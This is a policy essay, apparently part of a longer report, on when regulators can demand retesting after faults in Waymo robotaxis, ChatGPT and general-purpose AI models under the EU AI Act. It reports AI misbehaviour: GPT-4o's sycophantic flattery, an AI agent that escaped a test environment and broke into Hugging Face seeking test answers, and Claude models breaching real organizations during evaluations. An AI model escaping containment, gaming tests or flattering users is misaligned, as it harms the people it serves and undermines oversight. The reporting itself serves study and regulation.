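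One of the January cases had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On January 12 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus.

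The remote worker's mistake had the same result as the failure in the recall, but it was a different failure mode. A simulation of the driving software alone could have shown that the November fix worked without revealing this problem. A useful targeted test would have to include the remote workers who advise the cars.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Problems with construction zones lasted longer. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars respond better to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

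Waymo stopped freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company updated the software to address both problems and to slow the cars when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway rides began to resume on June 25.

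Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes. They included three cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on November 6, but three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the company added further restrictions on November 10 and 11.

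Waymo had responded to the problem three times, in April, June and November, and more cars had entered closed lanes after each response. The earlier changes may still have helped, since missing a sign on a ramp is different from driving between cones, and the number of cars was growing. But the repeated failures are a good reason to see test results before accepting a company's assurance that a fix has worked.

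Waymo emphasized that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, but this is weak evidence about whether the next one will. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible with a 24% chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane. They were not fully independent, since some of the cars entered the same closure.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for that fault when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described the filings on November 30, and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. The other recall followed a collision in May, when a car stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer and drove on. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault by November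 6.

### How many failures make a defect

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA's main powers apply after that. It can investigate a suspected defect, demand records, test vehicles and order a recall. Manufacturers usually file a recall before NHTSA orders one, as Waymo did, and these recalls are called "voluntary".

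*United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 decision of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit, largely determines how many failures amount to a defect. Wheels had broken on pickup trucks from the early 1960s, and General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. These include failures from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, but not from ordinary ageing and wear.

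"Significant" here means little more than "not trivial", and the failures need not affect a large share of the parts sold. A court should consider how often the part and comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to safety. It therefore takes fewer wheel or steering failures than radio failures to count as significant. The government also doesn't have to identify the engineering cause, which helps when the fault is in complicated software.

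This standard makes it hard for a company to defend itself with a good overall record. General Motors could not have excused its wheels by showing that its trucks had excellent brakes. Similarly, Waymo's low crash rate at intersections does not rebut the claim that its cars fail to recognize closed lanes. Thirteen cars entering construction zones in April and May would be a small fraction of 3,871, but the court did not require a large fraction. Waymo put the share of cars with the defect at 100% in its filing because they all used the same driving system.

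The companies have a better argument about comparable parts. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before deciding on the school bus recall. If human drivers did it ten times as often per encounter, Waymo could argue that its rate was not significant. The 1975 decision does not settle whether a human driver counts as a comparable part. The comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, which the recall filing does not include.

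### Checking whether a recall worked

NHTSA can open a recall query when it doubts that a recall remedy is adequate. It opened one into Tesla's recall of Autopilot, a driver assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation into crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added more warnings and checks on the driver.

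NHTSA opened a query into the recall in April 2024, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests of them. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May it asked Tesla for data to compare drivers' behaviour before and after the update, and mentioned 20 crashes in updated cars.

NHTSA could check the remedy without relying entirely on Tesla, but this was a single investigation of one update. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made related changes outside the recall, which shows how hard it is to evaluate a remedy while the manufacturer keeps changing the software.

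In November 2026 NHTSA opened a similar query into Waymo's school bus recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. But the period after the fix was much longer than the two months before it, so the fix could have reduced the rate of incidents considerably even though most of them happened afterward.

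Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA must determine whether the original fault remained after the update or the later incidents had other causes, such as the remote worker's mistake. Waymo also favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

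The law lets NHTSA order a manufacturer to take "specified action" if the agency decides, after a hearing, that the manufacturer has not reasonably met its duty to provide a recall remedy. NHTSA could perhaps argue that this includes a particular test. But it would first have to show that the existing remedy had failed, and the order would have to serve that recall.

### California's permits

California has more control because a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars there. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (offering the cars for public use). A company also needs approval to extend a driverless service to new areas or kinds of road.

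In October 2023 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise was then one of Waymo's main competitors. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that provided for measures narrower than suspension, such as limits on where a company drives or how many cars it uses. The DMV used a measure of this kind against Waymo.

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides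 in other states too. The company is still allowed to test on California freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The restriction has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then review the corrections. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, whereas NHTSA must show that there is a defect before it can order a recall.

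The DMV does not appear to have announced how much evidence will be enough. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 failure-free encounters with closed lanes to show that its cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000. It could collect some on the road with specialists at the wheel, but would probably have to simulate most. The encounters would also have to be varied, because 3,000 versions of the same row of cones would provide little evidence of how the cars handle a closed ramp.

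Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could help the DMV find dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash.

### A demand for a fix or a test after every update

None of these powers clearly creates a routine duty for a company to repeat the same scenario after each software update and send the regulator the results. A recall requires the manufacturer to repair an existing defect. When Waymo recalled cars for driving into flooded roads, it did not yet have a permanent remedy. NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the remedy once it had one, which is much less than requiring it to test every later release.

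NHTSA could write a safety standard for how automated cars must behave around school buses. The standard would need an objective test, which is difficult to write for so many possible situations, and manufacturers would still certify their own compliance. Because the law prohibits manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, the standard could discourage harmful updates, but it would not automatically require a new test after each one. NHTSA might obtain such tests more quickly through an agreement with a company to settle an investigation.

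California is closer to having this power. The DMV can keep a restriction until a company demonstrates that its cars are safe, so it could plausibly lift the restriction on condition that Waymo repeat the demonstration after relevant updates. Reports of the November order mention only the evidence Waymo needs to provide to return to freeways. After Waymo provides it, a later release could bring the fault back, much as the August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault.

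There is a good case for a repeated test here. Waymo already evaluates every new release against its own criteria, but that process did not stop the August release. If a fault appears in 1% of encounters with stopped buses, a test of 300 varied encounters has a 95% chance of revealing it. Adding these encounters to an existing set of simulations should cost far less than opening a valve or taking a diesel engine apart, though building realistic simulations takes work.

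However, such a rule could delay repairs. On October 30, 2025, Waymo decided to send out its school bus fix, and the first cars received it six days later. If a regulator had needed a month to approve the results, cars with a known fault would have stayed on the road longer unless Waymo suspended them. A better rule would let the company run the test and release an update that passes, while giving the regulator the results and the power to inspect them. The regulator could require advance approval only from companies whose fixes have repeatedly failed.

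Repeating the test after every small change to the map or the passenger app would be wasteful. But the school bus fault came from a change to how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, which an engineer might not have connected with stopping for a bus. A rule that covered only changes to school bus behaviour would have missed it. Any release that changes how the car perceives its surroundings, predicts movements or chooses its actions should probably require a new test.

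### Could a restriction cost lives?

Waymo argues that waiting for perfect technology would do harm. It cites a modelling study by RAND, a research organization, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In an earlier analysis, when its cars were driving more than four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented a serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, if a regulator had taken the whole fleet off the road for two months and human drivers had covered the same miles, there would have been about seven or eight more of these crashes.

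This is a serious argument against suspending the whole service for a fault in one scenario, but a weaker one against a narrow restriction. School officials in Austin asked Waymo only to stop driving during pickup and dropoff times, and the company refused because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's Austin figures allow a rough estimate of the harm such a pause would have caused. Its cars had 2.73 fewer injury crashes per million miles there than human drivers, so a pause that moved 100,000 miles of driving to average human drivers would have caused about 0.27 additional injury crashes. The pause would have been worthwhile only if it prevented at least as much harm around school buses. Nobody could have known in December 2025 whether it would, but the case for a pause became stronger once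 the violations continued after the fix.

This calculation is impossible for freeways because Waymo's comparison excludes them. Human drivers usually have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so Waymo's cars have less room to improve on human drivers there. The restriction also leaves the cars on surface streets, where their record is strong. It may even increase their mileage there, since a taxi that cannot use the freeway may still make the trip by a slower route.

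The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The falling rate is a good reason to let the company keep operating where it has done well, but it doesn't show that the cars can recognize a closed lane. Waymo needs results from closed lanes to show that, and it can collect them with specialists at the wheel while the restriction remains in force.

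## Chatbots: sycophancy and other faults that vary by model

An update to ChatGPT caused the chatbot to flatter its users four months before a software release made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means that a model agrees with users or praises them when it should correct them. It may abandon a right answer because the user objects, or encourage a foolish plan. All chatbots seem to do this to some extent, so a regulator needs to know how much each one does it and whether the latest version is worse.

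### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

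The fault came from training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

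Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts.

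User ratings were poor evidence here because people often like being agreed with. In the other industries, a good operating record could hide a fault that nobody had looked for, such as a loose disk in a valve, but the fault didn't improve the record. Sycophancy can improve it, because a flattering chatbot may well earn more thumbs-up than an honest one.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if user trials went well, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. These commitments were voluntary, and OpenAI could decide what counted as passing.

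### What the attorneys general asked for

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the effort, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*. The letter (Attorneys General, 2025) cites reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder and hospital admissions for psychosis. Part of its definition of sycophancy repeats OpenAI's description of the April update almost word for word.

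The letter makes 16 demands and asks the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. Under these demands, companies would test their models for harmful sycophantic and "delusional" outputs before release, publish the results before each rollout, and recall a product if they could not stop such outputs. They would also submit to independent audits and let academics test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

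These demands would have covered the missing test in April 2025, but they leave most of the details open. The letter tells companies to keep monitoring their products after release without saying how often they should repeat a test. It also sets no pass mark, which matters because it defines a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, and every chatbot sometimes produces one. The letter demands testing only for "potentially harmful" outputs, but a company and a prosecutor could easily disagree about which ones those are.

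Florida, which had signed the letter, sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Later that month, Ghaffary and Larson (2026) reported in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* that a group of states had asked the company for information and that the company was cooperating. Eight more states, five of which had signed the letter, sued on October 14. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

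OpenAI's spokesman answered that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* No court has yet ruled whether the allegations are true. A win for the states could force OpenAI to change ChatGPT without settling how often anyone must test it for sycophancy.

### How much models differ

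The simplest way to measure sycophancy is to object to a model's correct answer and see whether the model changes it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers an average of 46% of the time across ten models and seven tasks.

ELEPHANT, a widely used set of tests, measures behavior closer to what went wrong with GPT-4o. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), it checks whether a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance or accepts a doubtful assumption. One part uses posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. If the forum's readers blamed the writer and the model doesn't, the answer counts as sycophantic. *SyPS* (2026) uses two other parts, 3,027 requests for advice and 3,777 statements containing an unsupported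 assumption, to test nine models under different wordings.

The prompt's wording matters a great deal. *SWAY* (2026) scores six models on these forum quarrels, using 12 combinations of grammatical form and strength of commitment to a view. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Model | Average over 12 wordings | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
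| Gemma | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.40 |

Mistral's average sycophancy score is about four times Claude Sonnet's, so a single figure for "AI models" would be as misleading as a pooled failure rate for valves. But Claude Opus's scores on its best and worst wordings differ by more than any two models' averages do. Opus scored 0.51 and Gemma 0.49 when the prompt was a forceful instruction, but Opus scored almost zero and Gemma 0.38 when it was a forceful question. Someone who tested only one wording could therefore have concluded that the two models were about equally sycophantic, or that Opus was hardly sycophantic at all.

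It also helps to know how people behave in the same situation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. Waymo could defend itself by comparing its cars with human drivers, but on this evidence a similar comparison does not help chatbot companies.

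### Seven chatbots and the voting deadline

Factual errors also vary by model. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots with voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If the testers asked every chatbot the same number of these questions, the other four averaged an error rate of about 7%.

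The testers judged that some of the errors, found in 5.9% of the answers, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. In one answer that NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

The ranking's reliability depends on how many questions each chatbot was asked. With 30 questions each, a rate of one in three would have a 95% interval of about 17% to 53%, and a rate of one in ten would have an interval of 2% to 27%, so the intervals would overlap. With 300 each, the two rates would be clearly different. In a separate test of election answers, ISD, a research institute, used 400 prompts per model, enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points.

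The testers had done part of the work through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and the public website and found them similar.

Meta had raised a similar objection in early 2024, when researchers reported that answers from its Llama 2 model said Californians could vote by text message. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta replied that Llama 2 was meant for developers and that, when it put the same questions to its consumer chatbot, most of the answers directed users to official sources. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the testers' own account, conceded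 that developer interfaces might not behave like the public versions.

The objection is reasonable, but it is stronger when the company has results from the real product, as Meta did. In the 2026 dispute, the testers had compared the API with the product, and Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing. However, the comparison was the testers' own internal study, and their method was what was in question. A regulator could settle the matter fairly cheaply by putting the same few hundred questions to both the API and the product. If the answers differ, both sets of results are useful, because other companies build their own products on the API.

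### What "design" means for a chatbot

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes how the states' lawsuits target the way OpenAI designed ChatGPT. A chatbot's behaviour depends on several layers, most of which the company can change overnight, whereas a valve's design is set out in drawings and seldom changes after installation.

Developers first train a base model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. They then train the model further to hold a conversation and to prefer some kinds of answer. GPT-4o's sycophancy problem began in this later training, so two versions with the same base model can differ greatly in how sycophantic they are. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures models at successive stages of training, which can help identify when the fault appears.

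OpenAI used the system prompt as an emergency repair for sycophancy in April 2025 because it could change the prompt without retraining the model. A business that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model can write a different prompt, which may bring the fault back. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares 13 models as ordinary assistants and then with each of 275 characters written into their system prompts. Its 4,950 test prompts therefore produce more than 1.3 million combinations of character and test prompt for each model.

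Tools and interface features also affect a chatbot's answers. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company announced on October 20, 2026, that ChatGPT now had voting information compiled with state and local election officials. A test of ChatGPT's voting answers from early October may therefore be a poor guide to the product that voters used on election day. ChatGPT can also remember a user's earlier conversations, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint (2026) alleges that this feature was on by default. OpenAI has found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase. A tester with a new account would miss any effect that builds up over months.

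For testing purposes, a chatbot's design is the combination of model version, system prompt, tools and memory settings that a user encounters. Test reports should list all of these. Otherwise, a later tester can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the product or in the test.

### How many prompts, and at what cost

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful sycophantic answer to 1% of personal questions of a certain kind. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had asked one such question a week, that rate would have produced five million bad answers weekly. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, or about 3,000 if the fault appears in one answer per thousand.

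Some existing tests are much too small to detect rare faults reliably. One of the question sets in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) has only 53 questions, which would give it about a 41% chance of revealing a fault that appears in 1% of answers.

The computing cost is low. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Suppose a test conversation has five exchanges, with a 2,000-token system prompt, 100-token questions and 400-token answers. The model rereads the conversation at each exchange, so it reads about 15,500 tokens in total and writes 2,000. At an assumed $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, that costs about 26 cents. Another model can grade the conversation for about four cents more, so 299 conversations cost just under $90. Prices vary between models, and a model that reasons at length before answering writes far more tokens, but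 even ten times this cost would be less than $900.

Human review costs more. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each conversation, reading all 299 costs about $1,500. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Testing each update and also running a monthly test would take 17 runs and cost about $27,000 a year, including the reviewers. That is less than a fifth of the $150,000 that pipeline companies estimate for a single excavation.

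A serious programme would cost more, because 299 prompts cover only one form of the fault in one configuration. Ten forms in three configurations would need 30 such sets, which would cost about $47,000 a run, or $800,000 a year, if people read every answer. OpenAI could easily afford this, but it might be a burden for some of the smaller companies that received the attorneys general's letter. Those companies could reduce the cost by having reviewers read only the answers that the automated grader flags and a random sample of the rest.

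Many models would fail a test that looked for a single sycophantic answer, so a company often also needs to know whether its new release is more sycophantic than the last. If the old release is sycophantic in 10% of conversations and the new one in 15%, the tester needs about 690 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 10% to 11%, the tester needs nearly 15,000 with each. A repeated test of reasonable size would detect a large increase in sycophancy but could miss a series of small ones, so testers should also compare each release with one from a year or more earlier.

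### Testing after changes and on set dates

The faulty version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. A monthly test would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling within that period, while a suitable test before release could have caught the fault before it reached most users. Changes to a model should therefore be the main trigger for retesting, whatever retesting the law turns out to require.

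Letting the company decide which changes are important enough to test would be risky. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The individual changes had also passed their own tests, so the test has to cover the finished combination. Since each run is inexpensive, a rule could require one after any change to the model's training or system prompt, except changes that cannot affect its answers.

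Tests on set dates are still useful because a chatbot can get worse even if the company changes nothing. Its answers can become outdated when registration deadlines pass, and a model that searches the web depends on what other people publish. NPR reports that political campaigns now write material so that chatbots will repeat it. Outside testers may also be unable to tell when a company has changed its product, and regular tests can reveal unannounced changes. For voting information, weekly tests in the months before an election make more sense than tests spaced evenly through the year.

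### How such a test can mislead

Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or because the questions end up in the text they collect from the web. The model may then answer those questions well and still flatter people who ask something slightly different. To reduce this risk, testers can keep some questions secret and rewrite others for each run. This makes it harder for a company to check a result it disputes, so the tester should at least show the company the conversations in which its model failed, then replace those questions.

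Graders also make mistakes. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* grades answers by looking for key words and patterns, because paying people to read millions of them would be far too expensive. *Don't Blame The Preferences* and *SyPS* use other AI models as graders. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* raises the concern that researchers typically don't check whether such graders agree with people about what is sycophantic. If a grader misses a fifth of bad answers, the tester needs 373 prompts instead of 299 to detect a fault that occurs in 1% of answers. False alarms are harder to deal with. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good answers will produce about six false alarms and about three real failures in 299 conversations, so someone has to read the flagged answers before a regulator acts on them.

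A model that never changes its answers can also get a perfect score on a badly designed test, one in which users object only to correct answers. Researchers distinguish between giving up a correct answer and correcting a mistake after the user objects. A fair test needs prompts that check for each, so that a company can't pass by making its chatbot ignore users who are right.

The hardest problem is that the fault can take forms the test does not cover. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which caused concern by encouraging anger and impulsive decisions, might well have passed a test that consisted only of asking "are you sure?" about factual questions. NPR found another example when it asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All of them declined at first, but after its reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated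 views. People may disagree about whether such a list is a failure, but a test with one prompt per conversation would have recorded only the five refusals.

Some of the prompts should therefore be new in every run. The attorneys general asked companies to record and categorize users' complaints about sycophancy, and those complaints would be a good source of new prompts. The other prompts should stay the same long enough to compare releases fairly.

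## Who can order a general-purpose AI model to be tested again

Nonprofits, academics and the companies themselves ran the chatbot tests described so far. Among authorities in Europe and the United States, only the European Commission clearly has the power to run a test the company did not choose on a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT). California and New York have laws about reporting incidents, but neither state's law lets officials order a new test after an incident is reported. The US federal government asks companies to volunteer for testing.

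Two disclosures in July 2026 showed why the power to order new tests matters. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The agent had escaped from a test environment and was looking for the answers to the test, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations because someone had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected to the internet. A regulator would want to know whether other companies' models would do the same.

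### What the EU requires of providers

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

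Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale risks in question as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that breaks into other companies' networks clearly poses one of these risks. Severe sycophancy might count as harmful manipulation, but giving a wrong voter registration deadline probably would not.

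Article 55 does not specify how often a provider must repeat an evaluation, or whether an incident requires a new one. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes further. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a "Model Report" explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reason to think that explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

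- a material change in the model's abilities or behaviour, for instance after more training or when it gets new tools;
- a material change in how people use the model or in the products built on it;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model";
- new evidence or better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier assessment.

If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish updating its report on the model before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

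The phrase "or a similar model" is the closest these laws come to making one company's incident a reason for another to test. After the Hugging Face attack, other signatories should have asked whether their own models were similar enough to do the same. But each company makes that judgement itself and could conclude that its old tests already cover the problem.

Soares notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show by other means that it complies.

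The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These apply whether or not the company retests anything.

### When the Commission can do the testing

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of member state representatives. It may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the provider's documents are not enough to show this. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model that the Act classifies as having systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk.

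The second ground is unusually broad. The AI Office could use it to evaluate Google's model because of a failure in OpenAI's, without first showing that the two share a fault. It doesn't require a breach of the Act or an incident involving the model to be tested. The FAA, by contrast, must find an unsafe condition before it issues a directive.

The Commission can also choose the test. Its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), or for any access the provider gives its own staff. The Commission can make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which makes it harder to train the model on the test questions. It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous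 12 months. These powers would avoid a dispute like the one over testing Claude's election answers through its API.

Cost is a much smaller obstacle for the Commission than for the NRC or PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, because the Commission does not have to show that the benefits of a test exceed its costs. A provider could still challenge a demand as excessive, since the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and EU authorities must generally act proportionately.

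Repeated tests are harder to order than a single test. Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not limit the number of evaluations, but a request for access must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Testing a model after every update might therefore take a series of requests, unless the Commission can justify a single one that covers future versions. No court has considered this question.

The Commission might prefer to make the provider do the repeated tests. Under Article 93, it can request "mitigation measures" only if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider could object that a test isn't mitigation because it measures a risk without reducing it. The same article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models. The Commission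 could still fine a provider for neglecting that duty.

The easiest legal route is probably an agreement. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, and the commitments could include a test after each relevant update. The provider would have a good reason to offer them, because Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly.

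In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so an alarming incident alone is not enough.

### Requests for information, but no known evaluation

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed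 that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Article 91 allows such requests. They are the natural first step towards a test because the Office may evaluate a model for compliance only when the information it has gathered is insufficient. A provider that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92.

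The AI Office may not be able to run many evaluations, since its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. That seems sensible with so few staff, and it would give the Office earlier results to compare with any from after an incident.

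### What the omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 92 unchanged but made the AI Office responsible for most products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU, order access to their systems and, if it finds a violation, recover its costs.

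This could help with testing, because the Office could examine the finished chatbot as well as the underlying model. However, the Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act's duties on AI products, and the most demanding of those duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI covered by existing product safety laws. Products on sale before the first date will mostly be exempt unless the company substantially modifies them. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, but an ordinary chatbot will usually fall outside these rules.

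### California and New York: reports without retests

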